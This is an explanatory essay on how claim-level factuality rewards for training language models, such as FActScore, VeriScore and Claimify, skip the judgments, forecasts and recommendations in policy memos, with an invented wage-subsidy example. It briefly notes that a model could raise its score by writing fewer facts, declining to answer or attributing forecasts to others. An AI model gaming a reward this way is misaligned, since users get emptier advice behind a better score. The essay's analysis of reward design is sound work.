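# Judgments, causal claims and forecasts in policy advice that fact-checking cannot score

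## What a fact-checking reward does with a policy memo

A policy advisor tells a decision-maker what is happening, why, what is likely to come next and what to do about it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write such advice, and the developers who train them have to decide what counts as a good answer. One option is a factuality reward. Software splits each answer into separate claims, looks for sources on each, and scores the answer by how many claims the sources support. The method grew out of work on "hallucination", the tendency of language models to state false things fluently, and it suits text made up mostly of names, dates and figures.

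A policy memo contains checkable claims, meaning claims about a past or present event or state that available sources can support or contradict. It also contains judgments. These may be claims that one thing caused another (causal claims), that something will happen (forecasts), that a fact reveals what a minister intends (interpretations), or that the government should take some step (recommendations). None of these has a reference answer, meaning a settled answer, available at the time of scoring, against which someone could mark the claim right or wrong. The reasons differ by kind of judgment, but a factuality reward treats all four kinds much alike, and most judgments never reach the checker.

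### How a score changes a model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so it can give many different answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and an update to the model's internal weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model writes more of whatever the function rewards. Developers usually keep the model close to a reference version of itself during this training. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on factuality in long answers, defines the objective as maximizing the reward, subject to a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

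Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes its central quantity, the advantage, as an answer's reward minus the mean reward of its group. Suppose a group has four answers to one question, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. Training pushes the model toward the top answer and away from the bottom two.

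The arithmetic is also why developers like to score every claim. If the reward is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 for any other, four answers that each contain an error all score 0. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the attempt, even if one answer had a single error and another had ten. Scoring individual claims separates those two answers. *FARCA* (2026) also gives each fact its own signed score. Its verifier outputs a number *h* between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports a fact, and the formula 2*h* − 1 converts this to a value between −1 (contradicted) and 1 (supported), which then reshapes the training signal. All-or-nothing rewards are still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* uses one reward of each type for comparison.

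### From an answer to a number

The standard pipeline has four steps. A claim extractor, itself a language model, splits the answer into claims and selects which ones to check. A retrieval step searches for evidence on each selected claim. A verifier, usually another language model, compares the claim with the evidence and labels it. An aggregation rule turns the labels into a score.

*FActScore* (2023) introduced the approach that later fact-checking scores followed. It breaks model-written biographies into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each) and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of claims extracted from an answer that are supported. If 15 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, its precision is 0.75. The developers acknowledged that a model could raise its score by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer.

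*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, states three assumptions behind the measure: whether a source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact has equal weight, and the information in the knowledge source neither conflicts nor overlaps. These assumptions are reasonable for an actor's date of birth but doubtful for a memo to a minister. The annual cost of a scheme may matter much more or less to the decision than the number of firms in it, and official sources on the same scheme sometimes disagree.

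In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which used Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE also rewrote vague references and tried to remove irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found both SAFE and the earlier method a poor fit for ordinary answers, because they extract everything in a text as if it were all verifiable. The claims SAFE extracted included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". In a small test, SAFE's relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of those were relevant.

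Song and colleagues built VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state, with any necessary details of time and place. The extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after as context, so that it can replace "the scheme" or "she" with a proper name. The system then searches Google for each claim, and the verifier checks the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. It may label a claim supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none.

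When human annotators applied the fact-checking procedure to 320 claims, they found 55% supported, about 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single category, "unsupported". A false claim therefore counts the same as a claim on which the search found nothing. Better searching would not have resolved many of the inconclusive cases. The team followed up 15 of them by hand, reading full pages and running new searches, and could confirm one and weakly contradict one.

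For aggregation VeriScore borrows F1@K from SAFE. The aim is to stop a model from scoring well with two safe sentences. Let *S* be the number of supported claims and *C* the number extracted. Precision is *P* = *S*/*C*. Recall is *R* = *S*/*K*, capped at 1, where *K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full marks on quantity. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0.

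VeriScore sets *K* for each type of task to the median number of claims per answer across all models. For questions from a popular history forum, *K* was 21. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 then has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.71 and a score of 0.73.

The choice of *K* strongly affects the score. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, cites results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with *K* at 64 and 66.4 with *K* at 178. F1@K also favours longer answers. On a set of short factual questions, Song and colleagues found that 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, against 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's, but GPT-4o scored lower, partly because its answers averaged 3.4 claims and *K* was 4.

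VeriScore began as a way to compare finished models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) made it part of a training reward, running it on each sampled answer and combining the counts with terms for detail and relevance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a VeriScore reward takes about 33 searches and 235 seconds when the steps run one after another, and a FActScore reward about 52 searches and 198 seconds. Running the calls in parallel cut both times to around 11 seconds. Each claim the extractor drops saves a search, so developers have a practical reason, as well as the principled one, to keep the list short.

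### What extractors throw away

VeriScore's extraction prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, subjective statements, suggestions, advice and instructions. In one of its worked examples, the source sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back" and adds that the history of the league might have been different had he played elsewhere. The extractor should keep the fact that Garnett said those words and drop the claim about how history might have gone.

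This rule is sensible for the purpose its developers had in mind. Friendly advice is not a false fact, and a metric that marks it "unsupported" penalizes the model unfairly. But the rule causes problems when applied to a text whose purpose is to advise.

Claimify, an extractor from Microsoft Research, is more fine-grained. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes its selection stage, in which a model can keep a sentence, drop it, or rewrite it to leave only the verifiable part. It drops a sentence saying that a medical advance "could revolutionize transplantation", and also a tip to use public transport. Another example says that logging, mining, grazing and climate change threaten certain organisms, which "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts". Claimify keeps the list of threats but deletes the conditional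 forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, which would probably be important to a policy reader.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared extractors on answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Human annotators had found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences in these answers. Metropolitansky and Larson broke the sentences into smaller pieces of information. The table gives the share of verifiable pieces that each extractor captured and the share of unverifiable pieces that it excluded.

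| Extractor | Verifiable pieces captured | Unverifiable pieces kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |

These figures come from Claimify's own developers, who used a language model to label the pieces, though they agreed with 97% of its coverage labels when they reviewed 80 sentences by hand. If the figures are accurate, VeriScore filters out nearly all judgments, but also over two fifths of what it could have checked.

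Later extractors use similar filters. Magomere and colleagues, who trained a small model to do the splitting, instruct it to exclude conclusions and summaries, normative opinions, suggestions, and speculation or hypotheticals that the text does not attribute to anyone. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) first removes subjective comments and imperatives, along with the subjective parts of mixed sentences. It then checks whole sentences and breaks up only the complicated ones. Its filter is worded more loosely, admitting any objective statement that is verifiable "in principle" without mentioning forecasts, so a flat prediction could pass. The verifier would then most likely find too little evidence to decide.

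The prompt by Magomere and colleagues treats a sentence of the form "X predicts Y" as a verifiable fact about X, even where Y is speculative. Claimify's prompt likewise leaves unchanged a sentence reporting that some economists anticipate a sudden doubling of production costs while others predict a gradual rise. The checker can look up whether economists made these predictions, but whether costs will double does not affect the score. ElementCheck handles attribution less consistently. One of its worked examples starts with "According to satellite gravimetry analyses" and is reduced to a bare statement about the speed of ice loss in Antarctica, so the verifier checks how fast the ice is being lost, not whether the analyses reported it.

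The filters do not remove all causal claims. Magomere and colleagues prompt the extractor to preserve links such as "X happened because Y", and ElementCheck lists causal dependencies among its verifiable connections. VeriScore also lets some causal claims through. Song and colleagues discuss a claim that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search can confirm the title and the reputation without verifying that one solidified the other, and they note that long claims of this type are likely to be judged inconclusive. VeriScore labels inconclusive claims unsupported, the same label a fabrication would get.

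### The wage-subsidy memo

An invented case, with made-up figures, shows how these rules work together. A government subsidizes the wages of young workers, the scheme is about to expire, and a minister asks an AI advisor whether to extend it. The advisor's memo makes ten claims. The last column assumes a strict extractor that passes only events and states and treats each claim as a unit.

| Claim in the invented memo | Kind | Result |
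|---|---|---|
| Youth unemployment is 12%. | Checkable | Supported |
| The scheme cost 400 million last year. | Checkable | Supported |
| 50,000 firms took part. | Checkable | Supported |
| A neighbouring country ended its own scheme in 2024. | Checkable (false) | Unsupported |
| The scheme, not the economic recovery, cut youth unemployment from 15%. | Causal | No score |
| Most of the subsidized retail jobs would have existed anyway. | Causal | No score |
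| Without an extension, youth unemployment will pass 14% by December. | Forecast | No score |
| The opposition will back the bill this session. | Forecast | No score |
| The finance ministry's silence signals resistance. | Interpretation | No score |
| The government should extend the scheme for a year at a lower rate. | Recommendation | No score |

The verifier checks four claims against search results. It marks three as supported, using a page from the statistics office, a budget document and an annual report. The claim about the neighbouring country fails because the verifier finds that the scheme is still running. Factual precision is 3/4, or 0.75. F1@K is also 0.75 if *K* is 4. If *K* is 21, as it was for the history questions, recall falls to 3/21 and the score to 0.24.

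The other six claims don't affect any of these numbers. Precision would stay at 0.75 if the advisor forecast 30% unemployment instead of 14%, recommended closing the scheme tomorrow, or deleted all six claims. Correcting the error about the neighbouring country would raise precision to 1. Yet the minister asked whether to extend the scheme, and only the recommendation at the bottom of the table answers that question.

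A different extractor would change the tally somewhat. Claimify might keep parts of the judgments, such as that youth unemployment once stood at 15% or that the finance ministry has not commented, but it would still drop the interpretation of the ministry's silence. An extractor that preserves causal links could send the verifier the claim that the scheme, and not the recovery, cut unemployment. The verifier would then score that claim by what its search returns, whether or not the scheme worked. If it finds no page that makes the connection, the claim counts as unsupported and precision drops to 3/5, or 0.60, so the memo would have scored higher without its explanation. If it finds a press release in which the labour ministry credits its own scheme, the claim may well pass, and precision rises to 4/5, or 0.80.

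The rule on attributed statements has a similar effect on the forecast about the opposition. The forecast earns no credit as written. But suppose a newspaper columnist has made the same prediction in print, and the advisor writes "a columnist predicts that the opposition will back the bill". The extractor keeps this sentence because it is now a factual claim about the columnist, and the search finds the column. Precision rises from 0.75 to 0.80, although no one has assessed how the opposition is likely to vote.

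## Sorting claims by the reason they cannot be checked

The strict extractor sorts claims by type, so it gave all six judgments in the wage-subsidy memo the same result, "no score". Scoring them another way requires knowing why each one lacks an answer. Events in parliament will show within months whether the forecast about the opposition was right, but nobody will ever observe what youth unemployment would have been without the scheme. If a designer labels both claims "subjective", the reward will not take the forecast's outcome into account.

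Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before language models existed. Their analysts also write for officials who want to know what is happening and what will happen next, and several analysts have tried to identify which of those questions have answers.

### Known, knowable and undecided

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an officer briefing on aerial photographs of a foreign country. The officer says there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is almost certainly military, and that the country will probably lengthen the runways sooner or later. The photographs show the airfield, so its existence is as close to plain fact as intelligence gets. Somebody knows whether the airfield is military, but the officer has only circumstantial evidence, such as the military aircraft parked there, which Kent puts at about 90% of a proof. There may be nothing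 to know yet about longer runways, because the country's leaders may not have decided whether to build them.

Kent, who sat on the US Board of National Estimates, thought that the most important passages of intelligence writing contain far more estimates than facts. Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, drew a related distinction between secrets and mysteries when he testified to a government commission (Nye 1996, *Testimony of Joseph Nye*). A spy can steal a secret, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. Whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in a year was a mystery, with no answer for a spy to steal, since Yeltsin did not know either.

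Gregory Treverton, once the council's vice chairman, prefers the word "puzzle" for any question that already has an answer, secret or not. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, he contrasts puzzles with mysteries, whose answers depend on the way many factors will interact in the future. Puzzles can be very hard. In Prospect's *What Should We Expect of Our Spies?* (2011), he notes that the United States took a decade to find Osama bin Laden, and that participants in the decision to launch the raid put the odds that bin Laden was in the compound at no better than six in ten. But the raiders would have known at once if he had not been there. The date of the Soviet collapse was a mystery because it depended on what Mikhail Gorbachev did, and Treverton thinks the Soviet Union might have lasted past 1991 without him.

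A mystery can turn into a puzzle. Treverton writes that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the hijackers' plan was a mystery hidden among too many other warnings, and that afterwards investigators easily traced it. Every forecast changes in the same way once its outcome is known, so the label "mystery" or "puzzle" needs a date.

*Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, a paper by Jack Davis from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, reports that analysts and officials disagree most sharply about matters that are knowable but not fully known, such as whether Saddam Hussein had extended support to al-Qaeda. Officials rarely dispute what is known, such as what he said on television yesterday. They insist on making the final judgment themselves about what he would do in some future situation. Officials complained to Davis's colleagues that saying "we have no evidence" of something is unhelpful,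 and that analysts rarely admit that they also have no evidence against it. The same complaint could be made about a fact-checking score that counts inconclusive claims as unsupported.

### A procedure for any memo

The intelligence writers focused mostly on time and access. Policy memos also contain claims about what would have happened otherwise and what the government should do, so the procedure below adds questions for those claims.

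The reader should first split each sentence into single claims, then reword each claim until two people would agree on what would make it true. Kent learned the need for this in 1951, when a National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked his fellow board members what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The wording was so vague that even at the end of the year, when everyone would know whether the attack had come, they could not have said how good the estimate was. Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases, with "probable" standing for about 75%, give or take 12 points.

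Four questions then apply to each reworded claim:

1. Does an answer exist now? If so, can the checker get at it?
2. Will an answer exist later? If so, what event will settle it, and when?
3. Would the answer exist only in an alternative that nobody will observe?
4. Could people who agreed on all the facts still disagree about the claim, because it turns on meaning or values?

A claim may get a yes to more than one question, which is often a sign that it needs splitting again.

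The first question separates the checkable claims from facts that are hard to find or secret. A secret has no reference answer when the score is due, because nobody can give the checker one. A better search, a security clearance or a leak would supply it, but none of these would help with an event that has not happened. Claims of absence are especially hard to check. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) objects to an August 2025 FactCheck.org headline that said there was no evidence for President Trump's claims of rigged job numbers. It argues that no person or AI can search all existing information. This is a fair complaint about wording, but a checker can address it by reporting where it looked.

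The table applies the questions to the memo's six unscored claims.

| Claim in the invented memo | Where an answer could come from | Related fact that a checker could score now |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme, not the economic recovery, cut youth unemployment from 15%. | An unobserved alternative without the scheme | The rate was once 15% and is now 12%. |
| Most of the subsidized retail jobs would have existed anyway. | The same unobserved alternative | How many retail jobs the scheme subsidized |
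| Without an extension, youth unemployment will pass 14% by December. | Official statistics, if the scheme lapses | The current rate and the scheme's expiry date |
| The opposition will back the bill this session. | The vote | Any position the opposition has announced |
| The finance ministry's silence signals resistance. | The ministry's private view, if it has one | Whether the ministry has commented |
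| The government should extend the scheme for a year at a lower rate. | No observation alone; the choice depends on values | The cost and other factual premises |

The claim that unemployment will pass 14% is a conditional forecast because it applies only if the minister lets the scheme expire. In that case, the statistics office's figures will eventually show whether the forecast was right. If the minister instead extends the scheme, as the advisor recommends, nobody will see what unemployment would have been without it. Following the advice therefore removes the chance to test one of the reasons for it.

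The forecast about the opposition may be partly a secret, because the party's leaders may have already decided in private how to vote. It also looks like a mystery in Nye's sense, since they could still change their minds. The word "back" needs replacing too, because a party can support a bill in debate and then abstain in the vote.

The ministry's silence raises a similar problem. If the finance minister has written an internal note opposing the extension, there is a correct interpretation of the silence, but the note that would settle it is secret. If officials have not discussed the matter, the silence does not signal resistance. In many cases between these two, officials have doubts that some observers would call resistance and others caution. Treverton argues that US intelligence went wrong on Iraq's weapons partly by treating them purely as a puzzle. If analysts had asked about Saddam's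 thinking, they might have considered the possibility that he feared his local enemies more than the United States and boasted of weapons he did not have.

If every other question had an answer, only the recommendation would remain unsettled. Two ministers could agree on how many jobs were saved and how much each cost, and still disagree about whether the jobs were worth the money.

### Where professional fact-checkers draw the line

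Journalists who fact-check politicians include some claims that the automatic extractors drop. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, first defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", but this proved insufficient as its staff collected more claims. Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, describe the seven categories that the charity developed instead. They deliberately left importance out of the scheme because it changes with the news and is best left to fact-checkers.

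Eighty volunteers, recruited through Full Fact's newsletter, sorted 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of four UK political television programmes into the categories. They saw the two preceding sentences for context and had to choose one category for each sentence. The software stopped showing a sentence once five people had labelled it. A majority agreed on a category for 4,080 sentences.

| Category | Share | Example, shortened |
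|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | 54.8% | "What do you think?" |
| Other type of claim | 23.3% | The party promised free childcare. |
| Quantity, past or present | 9.9% | One in four patients wait over six weeks for a doctor. |
| Prediction | 4.4% | The IFS says school funding will have fallen 5% by 2019. |
| Personal experience | 3.0% | "I can't save for a deposit." |
| Correlation or causation | 2.6% | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility." |
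| Current laws or rules | 1.9% | How many children one adult may look after |

Full Fact counts causal claims and predictions as claims, but not personal experience, because public information cannot confirm it. Its test is closer to whether public evidence bears on a statement than to the strict extractor's test of a single event or state. Its example of a prediction, in full, makes three claims. It reports what the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute, said, forecasts a fall in funding and blames the fall on government policy. The scheme has no category for interpretations of someone's motives or for the speaker's own recommendations. The volunteers would have had to put these under "other" or "not a claim", and they disagreed far more about the boundary between those two categories than about any other.

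Konstantinovskiy and colleagues measured agreement among volunteer annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the seven categories, alpha was 0.46. They then tried two ways of reducing the labels to "claim" and "non-claim". When only quantities counted as claims, and predictions and personal experiences were left out altogether, alpha was 0.70. When quantities, causal claims, laws and predictions all counted as claims, it was 0.53. The two versions differ in several ways, so predictions and causal claims may not account for the whole drop. Full Fact's staff chose the broader version despite the lower agreement, because they worried more about missing a claim than about flagging too many.

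Software was even less reliable at making these distinctions. A classifier trained on these labels identified 79% of the quantity sentences but only 27% of the predictions and 13% of the causal claims. The labelled data included only 181 predictions and 107 causal claims, and the classifier used 2018 language technology, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) later adapted Full Fact's scheme to label almost 5,000 Hebrew sentences from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They kept its seven claim types and added "irrealis mood", linguists' term for wording that presents something as wished for or hypothetical. They also labelled each claim in a sentence separately. For example, one speaker says that four subcommittees have been appointed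 and that recommendations are due by the end of January. The annotators recorded a quantity and a rule, and marked both as worth checking. A checker can look up the rule because the duty to meet the deadline already exists, even though the deadline is in the future.

The scheme also records how a speaker presents a claim: whether as certain, probable or possible, with which softening words, and citing what source. These labels would help a checker find vague claims, but they do not show whether an answer exists. For example, an advisor may write flatly that the opposition will back a bill before the vote has taken place. Goldin and colleagues use "factuality" to mean how a statement relates to the world, and they warn against confusing it with truth.

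One of their worked examples shows that even labels this detailed can miss a judgment. A speaker says that many people, "perhaps" mostly ultra-Orthodox, prefer a certain centre for medical and religious reasons. The annotators labelled the sentence as a quantity worth checking and recorded two softening phrases, but no label covers the explanation of why people prefer the centre.

Three linguists labelled the same 100 sentences to test the scheme. In 35 of them, they disagreed about which claims the sentence contained. For the other 65, all three agreed on whether a claim was worth checking in 57% of cases. Their average pairwise kappa on this question, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58. Splitting sentences into claims is therefore likely to be a source of error for developers who rely on a claim extractor.

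### The dispute over predictions and causes

Political scientists have argued about whether fact-checkers should rate such claims. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticized fact-checkers for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events had occurred, and for treating a statement containing several facts as a single fact. They thought both habits came from a belief that facts are unambiguous and so not open to genuine political debate.

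Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, took this as a call to abandon fact-checking and attacked the evidence behind it. Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organizations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, so in her view their sample suffered from the same selection effects they criticized. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied that Amazeen had tried to infer the accuracy of fact-checks from their agreement with each other, which shared political bias would explain just as well. He also accused her of ignoring the difference between verifiable facts and unverifiable claims about the future, and of overlooking contestable claims about the causes of political, social and economic events.

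Amazeen's criticism of the sample weakens any claim about how common these faults are. The objection to rating predictions doesn't depend on the sample, because it applies even to a single rating. A fact-checker may say that a forecast has little support or conflicts with past experience, but it is a mistake to call it false before the date has passed. The complaint about statements that contain several facts also remains valid. Splitting such statements into separate claims helps, within the limits that the Knesset annotators encountered.

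Uscinski's point about agreement raises a serious problem for anyone building a factuality reward. Two language models that learned from much the same text may give the same wrong verdict, and a developer who measures a verifier by its agreement with another model could miss the error. His argument about causal claims is weaker. He calls them "contestable", but evidence can still count against many contestable claims, so it would be wrong to treat all causal claims as beyond checking. Journalism scholars have not settled the question. *Fact-checking in journalism* (Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues, 2025) lists causal relations among three deep-rooted problems for the theory behind fact-checking.

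### Borderline cases

A checker should be able to reject the causal claim in Full Fact's tetanus vaccine example. Nobody can observe what would have happened to any one woman without the injection, but the claim is general. If it were true, vaccinated women would have fewer pregnancies than similar unvaccinated women, and researchers could look for that difference across very large numbers of people. Strong medical evidence contradicts the claim, but an extractor that drops every causal claim would let an advisor repeat it without penalty. The memo's claim about the wage subsidy is much harder to test because it concerns one scheme in one country over a few years, while the economy was also recovering.

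Some forecasts conflict with existing facts. Suppose parliament has passed a law closing the scheme on December 31, but the advisor writes that firms will still receive the subsidy in January. Parliament could amend the law in time, so the forecast is not yet false. But if the advisor does not mention that an amendment would be necessary, the memo misleads the minister about the current law. The checker can score that omission now by comparing the memo with the law, and score the forecast in January.

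A recommendation may rest on a false premise. Suppose the advisor's main reason for closing the scheme at home had been the memo's false claim about the neighbouring country. A checker could mark that claim false, and the argument would lose its main support. The recommendation might still be sound, because a minister could close the scheme simply to save the 400 million. A reviewer would have to ask whether the advice still follows after the advisor corrects the error.

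*Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) compares five collections of labelled claims and finds that their definitions differ. A collection of tweets about COVID-19 accepts personal testimony as a way to verify a claim, while Full Fact treats personal experience as impossible to check. At least one dataset, a collection of speeches by US governors called PoliClaim, allows for sentences that mix fact and opinion. Annotators could answer "maybe" when a sentence seemed to contain some factual information but did not meet all the criteria. They then had to say whether it leaned towards fact or opinion, and the final labels were yes or no.

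That last step loses information that a reward designer would want. PoliClaim labels as factual a governor's statement that "I promised that our roads would be the envy of the nation". A checker can look up whether the governor made that promise, but can hardly check whether the nation envies the roads. PoliClaim labels as non-factual a speaker's statement that his side will win its battle in the courts, as he has "said all along". The prediction can't be checked yet, but a search of his earlier speeches could show whether he has said so all along.

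Checkability therefore comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no filter will misclassify many claims however its developer sets it. It would be better to keep each judgment whole, attach its checkable parts and record what would settle the rest. The parts must not stand in for the judgment, because the advisor could report both unemployment rates correctly and still be wrong that the scheme caused the fall.

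## Estimating how much of an advisor's value lies in judgment

Six of the ten claims in the wage-subsidy memo are judgments, but that 60% share is a poor guide to what the minister would lose without them, so their value needs a separate estimate. A memo may contain forty correct figures and a single judgment that determines the decision, and another may consist of opinions the minister already holds, which would add little.

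### Counting claims

While developing VeriScore, Song and colleagues measured the number of verifiable claims per sentence in different kinds of text. They had GPT-4 respond to 200 prompts from each of eight sources, then ran their claim extractor over the responses. The table gives six of the eight results.

| Source of the prompts | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Story premises (WritingPrompts) | 0.03 |
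| Chats that ChatGPT users had shared (ShareGPT) | 0.92 |
| Questions asking for a simple explanation (ELI5) | 1.71 |
| History questions (AskHistorians) | 1.90 |
| Requests for biographies | 2.08 |
| Paragraphs from recent non-fiction books, for GPT-4 to continue | 2.31 |

The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a whole story contained about one verifiable claim. The range is wide and matches what most readers would expect.

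These ratios measure checkable claims per sentence, not the percentage of claims that are checkable. Most of them are above 1 because one sentence can hold several checkable claims. The extractor does not count judgments. If the wage-subsidy memo makes ten claims in ten sentences and four are checkable, the ratio is 0.4. If the advisor joins the sentences in pairs, the ratio doubles to 0.8, although still only 40% of the claims are checkable.

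A true percentage would also depend on how finely the extractor splits the text. Song and colleagues show SAFE producing four overlapping claims about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum: that it is a place, a museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. A tool that splits facts this finely but leaves each judgment whole would make almost any memo look factual.

None of the eight sources consists of policy advice. The explanatory and historical questions probably come closest, because many of them are about why something happened. But a high ratio there doesn't mean that judgments are rare. Song and colleagues found complex assertions in long answers, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. This is partly an interpretation and partly a causal claim,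 and it could easily appear in a paragraph full of dates.

Kent's view that estimates outnumber facts in important intelligence writing has later support. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) describes the "vast majority" of substantive intelligence as relying on human judgment, but this too is a general observation, not a count. Full Fact's volunteers labelled sentences from political television, and predictions and causal claims together made up only 7% of them. A designer who wants the equivalent share for policy memos will have to label a sample of them.

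### What one claim is worth

For an advisor, a claim's worth can be defined as the gain in expected payoff from the decision it changes. Decision analysts call this the value of information. Suppose that extending the wage subsidy gains 100 million if the scheme creates jobs and loses 60 million if it does not, while letting it lapse gains and loses nothing. The minister thinks the odds are even. Extending then has an expected payoff of

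0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 million.

This is better than nothing, so without further advice the minister extends the scheme.

Now suppose the advisor makes a causal judgment about whether the scheme creates jobs, and that such judgments are right 80% of the time, both when a scheme creates jobs and when it doesn't. The minister extends the scheme if the advisor says it creates jobs and lets it lapse otherwise.

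| Does the scheme create jobs? | What the advisor says | Probability | Decision | Payoff (millions) | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 | Extend | +100 | +40 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | Lapse | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | Extend | −60 | −6 |
| No | No | 0.4 | Lapse | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 34 million. The judgment is therefore worth 14 million, the difference between 34 and 20.

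All of this gain comes from cases where the advisor says no, because after a yes the minister extends the scheme, as he or she would have done anyway. The advisor says no half the time. The estimated chance that the scheme works then falls to 20%, so extending it would lose 28 million on average (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60). Avoiding that loss half the time is worth 14 million. The designer has to value a judgment before knowing what the advisor will conclude, because rewarding only judgments that overturn the minister's plan would teach the advisor to disagree.

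The memo's statement that 50,000 firms took part is true, and a checker would give it full credit. But if the minister would make the same choice with 30,000 or 70,000 firms, the statement is a filler claim, meaning one that is true and supported but does not help answer the question.

An advisor's judgment can also be worthless. If the advisor is right with probability *a*, a minister who follows the advice can expect 80*a* − 30 million. This exceeds the 20 million available without advice only when *a* is above 62.5%, so a minister who knows the advisor is less accurate than that should ignore the advice. Even a perfect judgment would be worth only 30 million, so no advisor could justify a higher fee for this decision.

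Some checkable facts are worth as much as an advisor's judgment. Suppose the statistics office has published a trial of the scheme, the minister has not seen it, and the findings of such trials are right 80% of the time. A sentence reporting the result would be worth 14 million, the same as the advisor's judgment, and a checker could score it. The minister would still need another causal judgment, on whether a result from the trial period holds now that the economy is recovering.

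The payoffs also affect how the advisor should express a judgment. Extending the scheme is the better choice whenever the chance that it works is above 37.5%, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. At 40%, an advisor could truthfully write that the scheme probably doesn't create jobs, and a minister who took this as advice not to extend it would make the wrong choice. Davis describes a similar gap between analysts and officials. An analyst who calls something unlikely usually means odds of about three to one against, and is ready to move on. An official with a policy to advance may think a one-in-four chance is worth pursuing.

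The calculation covers only one decision, so it leaves out any improvement the advice makes to later ones. It also depends on payoffs that someone has to choose, and two ministers might reasonably value the same jobs differently.

### Judgments that rest on false facts

Someone defending factuality rewards could reply that judgments rest on facts, so checking the facts also protects the judgments. The memo supports this argument. Suppose the advisor credits the scheme because youth unemployment in the neighbouring country stopped falling after that country ended its own scheme, but the neighbour never ended it. The comparison then gives the minister no evidence, and the advisor's judgment is right only 50% of the time.

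If the minister knows that the premise is false, the judgment is worth nothing, because the minister ignores it, extends the scheme and can expect 20 million as before. If the minister still trusts the judgment, the expected payoff falls to 10 million (0.25 × 100 − 0.25 × 60), which is 10 million less than with no advice. An advisor who caught the error and rebuilt the judgment on sound evidence, restoring its 80% accuracy, would raise that payoff to 34 million. For this minister, finding one false fact leads to a gain of 24 million, which is more than the judgment was originally worth.

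So checking facts can be very valuable, even when the judgments matter most to the reader. But factual precision weights every claim equally, so an error about the number of firms would lower the memo's score as much as the error about the neighbouring country.

It is also hard to say what share of the value in the example lies in judgment. Suppose a true fact changes no decision by itself, and the judgment is no better than a coin toss without that fact, but together they are worth 14 million. Removing either one loses all 14 million, so if each is credited with the loss from removing it, their shares add up to 200%. A designer can measure how much worse decisions become without a given kind of claim, but the results for different kinds may not add up to 100%.

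An advisor could also pass every fact-check and still reason badly. Davis writes that analysts rely on assumptions drawn from their expertise, as well as on facts, to make sense of incomplete or contradictory information. He considers the resulting judgments usually well founded, but analysts often cannot demonstrate them to a sceptical colleague from the available evidence.

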